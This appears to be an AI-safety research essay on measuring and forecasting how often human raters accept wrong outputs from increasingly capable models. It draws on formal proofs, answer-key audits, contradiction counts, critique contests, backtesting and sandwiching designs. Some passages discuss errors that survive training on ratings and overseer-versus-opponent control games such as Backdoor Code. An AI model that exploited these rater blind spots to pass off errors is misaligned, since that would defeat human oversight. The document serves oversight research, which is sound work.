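In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the rater. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checker applies the same rules to every step, however persuasive the author is, so the capability gap shouldn't matter.

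On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

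Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another check, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The main question left for humans to judge was whether a short formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

People can easily skip that judgement when a result is less famous. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, warns that AI-written code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet done them systematically. The post estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't even state the paper's main result (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, on Mathstodon). One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since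 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader could easily assume it did.

Checkers can also have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that two checkers accepted a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture because each had a different bug. Lean now includes a checker called con-leche. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), it has a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, as long as set theory is. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under heavy human supervision. The software that runs con-leche could still have bugs, so Lean also includes a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

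A formal proof establishes that a theorem is true, but other arguments for it can still be wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis that appeared at about the same time. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. A rater who approved such a draft because its conclusion is true could be accepting a wrong proof.

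People also can't yet read the correct proof in any ordinary sense. Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

Formal checking is becoming practical for more of mathematics. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task for which a mathematician held a five-year grant. But formal checking requires a precise statement to prove, and most work outside mathematics and software doesn't have one.

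### Answers that are hard to find but quick to check

Some answers don't need a long proof. For example, in July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the model Claude Fable. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) explains that the conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole.

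A person can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the Jacobian determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that verify Alpöge's example. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its formal check to the day of the announcement. Anyone who runs such a check is very unlikely to be fooled, even by a model that is far better at mathematics than they are.

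A judge who relies on memory can still reject something true, which is the opposite of being fooled. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and that the problem was still open. Errors like this would lower the approval rate for right outputs, so that rate may also change on superhuman tasks, where more of the right answers will contradict what raters believe.

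Quick checks usually work in only one direction, because one counterexample can refute a general claim but no single example can prove it. If a model reports that it searched for a bug and found none, there is no short answer to check.

### Physical tests and later outcomes

People can often check claims about the physical world by running an experiment or waiting to see what happens. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that many superhuman abilities will go unnoticed without such checks, because people usually grade AI against human judgement.

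His main example is chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and their grades would have ranked programs correctly for decades. This would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Ratings based on games between programs can still track improvement beyond that point, but most work has no equivalent of winning a game.

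Outcomes also measure a system's performance only under the conditions people allow. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. But the cars must obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

Medical diagnosis shows how human grading can penalise a better system. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have cancer, but radiologists can see it on only 50 of the scans. One system flags those 50, and another flags all 70. Graded against the radiologists, the first is perfect and the second has 20 false alarms. A follow-up a year later may show that the second system was right every time. Until then, a rater who rejected its 20 extra diagnoses would have counted as correct, and so would a rater who was fooled into accepting the first system's all-clear for the same 20 patients.

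Errors in treatment advice are even harder to measure. If a doctor rejects a model's drug recommendation because it looks wrong, the patient never takes the drug and nobody learns whether it would have worked. Even when the doctor follows the advice, one patient's outcome may be weak evidence of whether the advice was good, because patients can recover after bad treatment and die after good treatment.

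The problem is smaller on tasks where people determine the right answer. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so no model could be better at reading it than people as a whole. He also distinguishes beating the best single human from beating whichever human does best on each question. An answer key written by specialists can show that a model beats the best single human, because no one person knows everything in the key. But it can't show that a model knows more than every specialist, because correct answers the specialists didn't know would count as errors.

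### Contradictions and disagreements

If a model gives two incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so researchers can detect an error without knowing the correct answer. Suppose they ask each question twice in different words and the answers conflict on 12% of the questions. Then at least 6% of the model's answers must be wrong.

Contradictions can also reveal that raters were fooled. If raters separately approve two answers that contradict each other, they must have accepted at least one error. If this happens with 8% of pairs, at least 4% of all outputs are accepted errors, even though nobody knows which answers were wrong.

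These figures are only minimums, because a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes the test. Training may make such errors more common. On the reading task, the model that Wen and colleagues trained contradicted itself less after RLHF without becoming more accurate.

Comparing different models can expose some of these consistent errors. Gorbett and Jana tested whether a second model's surprise at an answer identifies errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. On MMLU exam questions, surprise scored an average of 0.73 at separating wrong answers from right ones, and the first model's uncertainty scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty scored 0.50, so it did not help separate that model's wrong answers from its right ones. On some trivia questions, however, a model's own uncertainty worked better than the second model's surprise.

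A score like this can help decide which outputs to examine first, but it doesn't measure how many are wrong. Deciding how much surprise counts as an error again requires known answers. Disagreement between complete answers does give a minimum for the models' combined error rate. If two models give incompatible answers to 20% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. They could both be wrong on many of the other 80%, since models often share errors.

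### Answers that survive criticism

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test models when people can no longer write the questions, know the answers or follow whole solutions. They call an answer "critique-resilient" if no critic can identify a specific, checkable error in it within a fixed budget. The critic might point to a counterexample to one step, a failing test or an algebra mistake. A person who can't understand a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that line 12 doesn't follow from line 11.

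The test is a contest between two models. The first writes a question and answers it, and the second may challenge both. If a challenge succeeds, the question is dropped. Otherwise the second model answers the question, and the first either accepts the answer or names an error in it. The two can debate the alleged error, and then a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide.

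Marro and colleagues ran this with eight models on 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. They modelled the chance that an answer survives as

chance of survival = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − strength))

where strength belongs to the answering model and difficulty to the question. Both are estimated from the results of the contests, so nobody has to say in advance how hard a question is. The strength ratings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics contests. With only eight models, some of them much weaker than others, this shows that the method can separate strong models from weak ones, but says less about whether it can rank the strongest.

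Weak judges did well, which is the more relevant result for a forecast. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human verdicts 93.4% of the time, and the much stronger GPT-5.2 agreed 90.2% of the time. All the published agreement rates are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that they are based on 61 cases. If so, the two models differed by only two cases. The human judges could use language models for help, which may have made agreement more likely.

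If the people checking the alleged errors are reliable, an answer is wrong whenever they uphold a criticism of it. An answer with no upheld criticism may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed the error. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and its critics can prove 70% of those errors. The critics then prove errors in 14% of all answers and miss errors in another 6%. Without an answer key, nobody can distinguish this from a model that is wrong 14% of the time and has critics who find every error. Like counting contradictions, counting upheld criticisms gives only a minimum error rate, but it can also detect errors that a model makes consistently.

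Marro and colleagues say that the method suits fields where most errors have short, checkable evidence, and that an answer that survives today's critics may fail against better ones. Their reason for wanting such a method has become stronger since their paper came out in February 2026. The paper cites a score of 31.3% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, so even these problems now do little to separate the best models.

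### When the answer key is wrong

Human answer keys also become less reliable as problems approach the limit of what experts can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most answers were hard-to-guess numbers, so grading should have been simple.

GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and other tools, got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several of these answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. A rater who had accepted those answers would have been counted as fooled because the answer key was wrong.

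The corrections came from looking at answers that differed from the key, so a mistake made by both the model and an expert would have gone unnoticed. Such shared mistakes are possible, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

A larger audit found the same kind of problem in older tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six sets of physics problems. They attributed 308 apparent or potential errors to the following causes.

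| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Right answer that the grader marked wrong | 95 | 31% |
| Genuine mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

In one set, PHYBench, the physicists examined 56 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. On 40 of them, the model was right and the automatic grader had failed to recognise its answer. For example, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. A perfect rater would accept all 40 answers, so its fooling rate, measured against the original grades, would be at least 71%.

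After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CritPt, one of six sets of research problems, rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. Part of the rise comes from different grading and a smaller set of questions. On four of the six sets, the physicists who checked the answers looked only at questions where every attempt had been marked wrong, so they couldn't find wrong answers that had been marked right, and their checks could raise a model's score but not lower it.

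Errors in the answer key also distort the trend. Suppose a key marks 5% of correct outputs as wrong and makes no other mistakes. Suppose also that raters accept 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model they are judging.

| Model's true accuracy | True fooling rate | Measured fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 42% |
| 90% | 40% | 56% |
| 99% | 40% | 82% |

As the model improves, its real errors become rare, and errors in the answer key make up more of the outputs marked wrong. The measured fooling rate doubles although the raters haven't changed. A forecaster could easily mistake this for evidence that people are worse at judging better models.

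The measured rate can also be too low. Suppose raters accept 40 of 100 wrong outputs, and the experts who wrote the key missed 30 of those 40 errors. The key then lists only 70 outputs as wrong, and raters accepted 10 of them, so the measured fooling rate is 14% instead of 40%. Which effect is larger depends on whether the experts tend to miss the same errors as the raters, which is hard to find out without a better key.

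### Whether checkable tasks can stand in for the rest

All of these substitutes work best on tasks with a definite answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In physics, for example, Chandra and colleagues point out that a checkable calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, chosen a question and put it in a form that can be calculated. In their experience, current agents have poor taste in problems and are not good at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and had not fully solved any of them.

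So within a single project, the capability gap can be positive for the calculations and negative for the choice of what to calculate. A fooling rate measured on the calculations would not apply to the project as a whole. Experts may catch a poor choice of question more easily than a subtle error in a calculation, at least while they are still better than the model at choosing questions.

Over time, the rates from checkable tasks seem more likely to be too low for open-ended work. Raters can run tests on code but not on a research plan. Developers can also reward models for correct answers on checkable tasks, while for open-ended work they rely more on ratings, which can favour errors that raters miss. Both differences would make people easier to fool on open-ended work once models are as good at it as people are.

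Researchers could remove the first difference by hiding the check. For example, they could take a statement that a computer has proved, have a model argue that it is false, and ask mathematicians to judge the argument without telling them about the proof. The argument must be wrong, even if no mathematician could have settled the question alone. The statement would have to be obscure, since everyone now knows about the Riemann hypothesis.

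This would give a real fooling rate on questions beyond human ability, but only for errors a model is told to make. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against a model's own mistakes than against wrong answers researchers had assigned. The rate would also cover only mathematics, where a single false step makes a proof wrong. A research plan can be bad without containing a false step, and experts may never agree on whether it was bad.

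## Fitting a curve to today's rates and testing its forecast

A forecast of F(g) needs fooling rates at several capability gaps, because one well-measured rate, even on a superhuman task, is only a single point. It also needs a curve that fits those rates and a reason to trust that curve beyond the last measurement. Finding that reason is the hard part, because very different curves can fit the same points.

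### Two curves through the same points

Suppose the same raters judge three successive models, each one step more capable than the last, and accept 20%, 26% and 33% of their wrong outputs. Let g count the steps from the first model. A forecaster might fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that rises towards 100%:

F(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.39 − 0.34g))

Another forecaster might fit one that levels off at 50%:

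F(g) = 0.5 / (1 + e^(0.42 − 0.53g))

| Step | Measured | Curve rising towards 100% | Curve with a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19.9% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 26% | 25.9% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 33% | 33.0% | 32.7% |
| 5 | none | 58% | 45% |
| 10 | none | 88% | 50% |

Both curves fit the measurements to within a percentage point, but at step 10 one gives 88% and the other 50%. Either could be right. The rate would approach 100% if raters came to rely entirely on what the model tells them, but it would level off at 50% if a test that raters can always run kept revealing half of all errors.

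Measuring the same three steps more precisely would hardly help. If raters judge n wrong outputs, the standard error of the fooling rate is √(F(1 − F)/n), which is 2.5 to 3 points for 250 judgements. The curves differ by about half a point at most over those steps, so telling them apart would take tens of thousands of judgements per step. Because only wrong outputs count, a model that is wrong 10% of the time has to produce 2,500 outputs to supply 250 judgements.

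Even if a forecaster knew that the first curve had the right shape, the forecast would be imprecise. With 250 judgements per step, the 95% range for the curve's value is about 38% to 75% at step 5 and about 55% to 98% at step 10. A later measurement of 45% at step 5 would therefore fit the second curve very well without ruling out the first.

### What the curve takes for granted

Both formulas have g as their only variable, so they hold only if the other factors that affect the fooling rate stay the same, and many of those factors are already changing.

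| What has to stay the same | What is known about it |
|---|---|
| The mix of tasks | People give better models harder work, some of it harder to check |
| The kinds of error | Training on ratings tends to remove the mistakes that raters notice and leave the ones they miss |
| The amount of selection | It varies between developers and training runs, and can raise the fooling rate with no change in the gap |
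| The raters and their conditions | Visitors to Chatbot Arena became stricter from month to month, and AI help changes which errors people catch |
| The scale of capability | Existing scales run out of hard tasks or change their meaning as new models arrive |

An experimenter can hold the tasks, the selection and the raters' conditions constant, but not the kinds of error, because those depend on the model. A stronger model given the same problems will fail on fewer of them, and in different ways.

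When someone builds a model at "step 10" on the capability scale, there may be no agreed way to tell that it has reached that level. METR rates models by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Chatbot Arena ratings have no such limit, but *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rating has meaning only within the pool of models that produced it, and the pool keeps changing.

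### How other AI forecasts have fared

No one seems to have tested a forecast of how often models will fool human raters. Forecasts of what models can do have been tested, with mixed results.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which other researchers had tried to predict models' scores from how well the models predict text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, they fell as models got better, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend. Results also depended on details of the set-up. On a commonsense quiz, one team's scores followed a clean curve and another's followed an irregular one. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one team found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of ability, but a wider range revealed one. Three raters' scores from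 three similar models could mislead in the same way.

A better horizontal axis can help. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more regular pattern, in which models that predict text equally well have the same capabilities. Wang's experiments suggest that the better axis for fooling rates may be how well the judge can initially tell right answers from wrong ones.

Pimpale and colleagues made one of the more successful forecasts. They used a straight line to predict Arena ratings from release dates, then an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from the ratings. In February 2025, they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the actual figure at the end of 2025 as 81%. The forecast was reasonably close but too high, even though the researchers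 had warned that their method might be too conservative. They were far less sure when agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

Forecasts of time horizons have erred in the other direction. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits a forecast from January 14, 2026. The best measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the researcher predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The researcher concluded that the forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

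One difficulty was deciding which trend to extend. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons were first estimated to double every seven months, but that results from newer models suggest about 3.5 months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by 116. METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up, but only six data points supported it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability by fitting each curve to earlier models and scoring its predictions for later ones. On three measures, a pair of lines did best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and a flatter one for the rest. Progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models, but nobody could have fitted their line before those models existed. Several other accelerating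 curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth.

Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train on the results. The fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. A capability gap could therefore grow at quite different speeds on different tasks, and a forecaster who uses a general trend for g may be wrong about the gap on the task that raters judge. The forecast of persuasion from model size failed for a related reason. Its data didn't include conversation or changes in later training.

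Forecasts can reach much further when the model stays the same. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds of queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among tens of thousands. They estimated each test query's chance of producing a harmful answer, applied a mathematical transformation that put the ten highest chances roughly on a straight line, and extended that line. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

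This works only if the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. A similar method might forecast how the fooling rate grows when a developer selects from a hundred times as many answers by the same model. A more capable model is a new source, so the method would not help forecast its fooling rate.

### Backtesting

Forecasters can test a curve without waiting for future models by fitting it to older models and checking its predictions against newer ones. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted their method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 points for the best models of each period.

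Researchers could test a fooling-rate curve the same way. They could collect outputs from several generations of models and have one group of raters judge them all in shuffled order, without knowing which model wrote which. This would keep drift in the raters' standards from distorting the comparison between models.

But passing a backtest may mean very little if the steps are short. Suppose a forecaster had fitted the two curves to steps 0 and 1 only. The curve rising towards 100% would have predicted 33% for step 2, and the curve with a ceiling of 50% would have predicted 32%. The measured rate was 33%, with a standard error of 3 points, so both would have passed. Pimpale and colleagues similarly acknowledge that some of their test periods lasted only two months, so they have little evidence about how well their method works over longer periods.

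An accurate forecast would show that the curve works for a step or two among existing models. It would be stronger evidence if the test period included a change in how developers train models, such as the arrival of reasoning models, because more such changes will probably happen.

### Weaker raters in place of stronger models

A backtest cannot check a forecast at capability gaps between model and rater that are wider than those in its data. Researchers can create wider gaps by choosing weaker raters, as in sandwiching, a design Bowman and colleagues took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model is more capable than non-experts, who lack some of its knowledge or skill, but less capable than experts, who can judge its work reliably.

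The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model. They may question it, retrain it or have copies of it debate each other, but they may not use anything the experts have said or written. The experts check the result only after the non-experts are satisfied and stop. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and run the experiment again. They eventually want a method that succeeds on the first attempt, because nobody could check a superhuman model's work as the experts do here.

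Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in their own experiment. Participants could only talk to the model, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. This made the experiment much cheaper, but an answer key can't show how much better the model would have done under careful expert supervision.

The design can also supply points for F(g). If beginners, students and professionals all judge the same model, their fooling rates give points at three different gaps. This works only if weakening the rater has the same effect on the fooling rate as strengthening the model.

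The rating lines that Engels and colleagues fitted show how weakening the overseer can fail as a substitute for strengthening the opponent. Each change shifts the odds according to the slope of that player's line. In Backdoor Code, the opponent's slope was much steeper, so weakening the overseer would make the game look safer than it is. In Debate, the overseer's slope was steeper, so weakening the overseer would make the game look more dangerous than it is.

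A successful sandwiching experiment would show that a curve, or a method of oversight, holds across the gaps between existing groups of people. A beginner checking work that an expert understands is still in a different position from humanity checking a superhuman model:

- What the beginner lacks is usually in a textbook, and somebody could explain it. For superhuman work, the textbook might not exist and the explanation might need ideas that nobody has yet.
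- The experiment counts only errors that the experts found. A superhuman model would also make errors that experts miss, and those are the ones a forecast is mainly about.
- If developers train a future model on ratings from the people who judge it, its remaining errors will be ones that got past those same people. Beginners in an experiment mostly face a model that learned from someone else's ratings.

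However, sandwiching could overstate how often people would be fooled about an important enough question. A beginner in an experiment works alone for a few minutes, while humanity could put thousands of specialists on such a question for years.

It is also getting harder to find experts for the top of the sandwich, as the errors in the theoretical physicists' answer key showed.

### Stand-ins for research nobody can check

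Most sandwiching experiments use questions with definite answers. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with fuzzy research tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies about a model's safety, and propose two stand-ins for them.

Specialists can judge some fuzzy tasks that other people can't. For example, a panel of specialists might decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and researchers would then test whether outsiders can reach the same verdicts with various kinds of help. If the outsiders succeed, they can reproduce the specialists' judgement, including any mistakes the specialists share. Since specialists often disagree on such questions, the answer key might just be the majority opinion.

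The other is research that people finished after the model's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through such a project and asking it to carry on. Raters who haven't seen the outcome could then judge the agent's conclusions, and researchers could compare those judgments with the project's eventual findings. This comes closer to the superhuman case because neither the model nor the raters know the answer at the time, so the raters would have to catch wrong conclusions by judging the work itself.

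Still, people finished these projects, so all of the answers were within human ability. The original finding might also be wrong, or the agent might reach a different conclusion that is just as sound.

The supply of suitable projects is also shrinking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the time between a model's training cutoff and the present keeps getting shorter, which leaves fewer questions settled in between. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, for which more finished research is available. But then the most test material is available for the models with the smallest capability gap.

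Neither stand-in removes the basic difficulty, which Bowkis and colleagues describe in connection with training. Researchers can't directly measure how well a result carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. They can only test whether it carries over between tasks they can evaluate. The more of these transfers succeed, the more reasonable it is to expect another to succeed.

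### A study that could prove a forecast wrong

The following design would test a forecast of F(g) on programs, where the answer key is fairly trustworthy. The sizes are rough but large enough to detect the kinds of failure described above.

**Models.** Researchers choose six models released over about two years, all with downloadable weights so that no developer can change or withdraw one during the study. Each model writes only one program per problem.

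The researchers write 2,000 new programming problems with thorough hidden tests. The problems must be new because the models may have trained on published ones. They must also be hard enough that even the strongest model fails a fifth of them, which gives at least 400 wrong programs per model. The tests also need close checking. METR (2026) warns that if even 2% of tasks are broken, no model can appear to be 99% reliable. Faulty tests would also distort the strongest models' fooling rates most.

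There are three groups of raters: people who have just finished a first programming course, computer science students, and professional programmers. All get 15 minutes per program, the same tools and the same pay. Each group judges 400 wrong programs and 200 right ones from every model, in shuffled order and without knowing which model wrote them. That makes 10,800 judgements in total, or about 2,700 hours of work.

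A rater who rejects a program must also say what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues argue that a rater's correct verdicts predict performance elsewhere less reliably if nobody knows whether the rater found the real flaw. A rater who correctly rejects a program because its style looks odd may misjudge the next model's programs.

**Scale.** The raters also try to solve a sample of the problems themselves, which puts people and models on one scale. If a model solves a share a of the problems and a group of raters solves a share r, a simple measure of the gap is

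g = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(r / (1 − r))

This is a basic version of the method Epoch AI used to combine several mathematics tests. Epoch AI's method also accounts for how hard each question is.

The researchers first collect verdicts on the four oldest models, which gives 12 combinations of model and rater group, and fit their curve to the fooling rates. Then, before anyone judges a program written by either of the two newest models, they publish a prediction for each of the six remaining combinations, with a 90% range no wider than 20 percentage points. They should also make predictions with rival curves, including one with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 50%.

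A curve fails if three or more of the six measured rates fall outside its ranges. If the ranges were sound and the errors independent, this would happen less than 2% of the time. A curve also fails if its average error is no smaller than the average error from assuming that each group's fooling rate will stay where it was for the fourth model.

The design can directly test whether weaker raters can stand in for stronger models. Suppose beginners solve 20% of the problems and an older model solves 50%, while professionals solve 50% and the newest model solves 80%. The gap in log-odds is 1.39 in both cases. If only the gap matters, the two fooling rates should agree to within about 7 percentage points, with 400 wrong programs each. A larger difference would mean that results from beginners can't be applied directly to experts.

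People sensibly defer to a model that is usually right, but the fixed mix of right and wrong programs leaves this effect out. The researchers could measure it by giving some raters each model's natural mix and telling them how often the model is right.

They could also repeat the test with each of the two newest models writing 16 programs per problem and submitting the one that scores highest on a reward model trained on the raters' earlier verdicts. If a curve is accurate for single programs but not for selected ones, its forecasts will probably be too low for models that developers train on human ratings. They could then use legal or medical arguments, with flaws that specialists have marked in advance, to test the curve where raters have no program to run.
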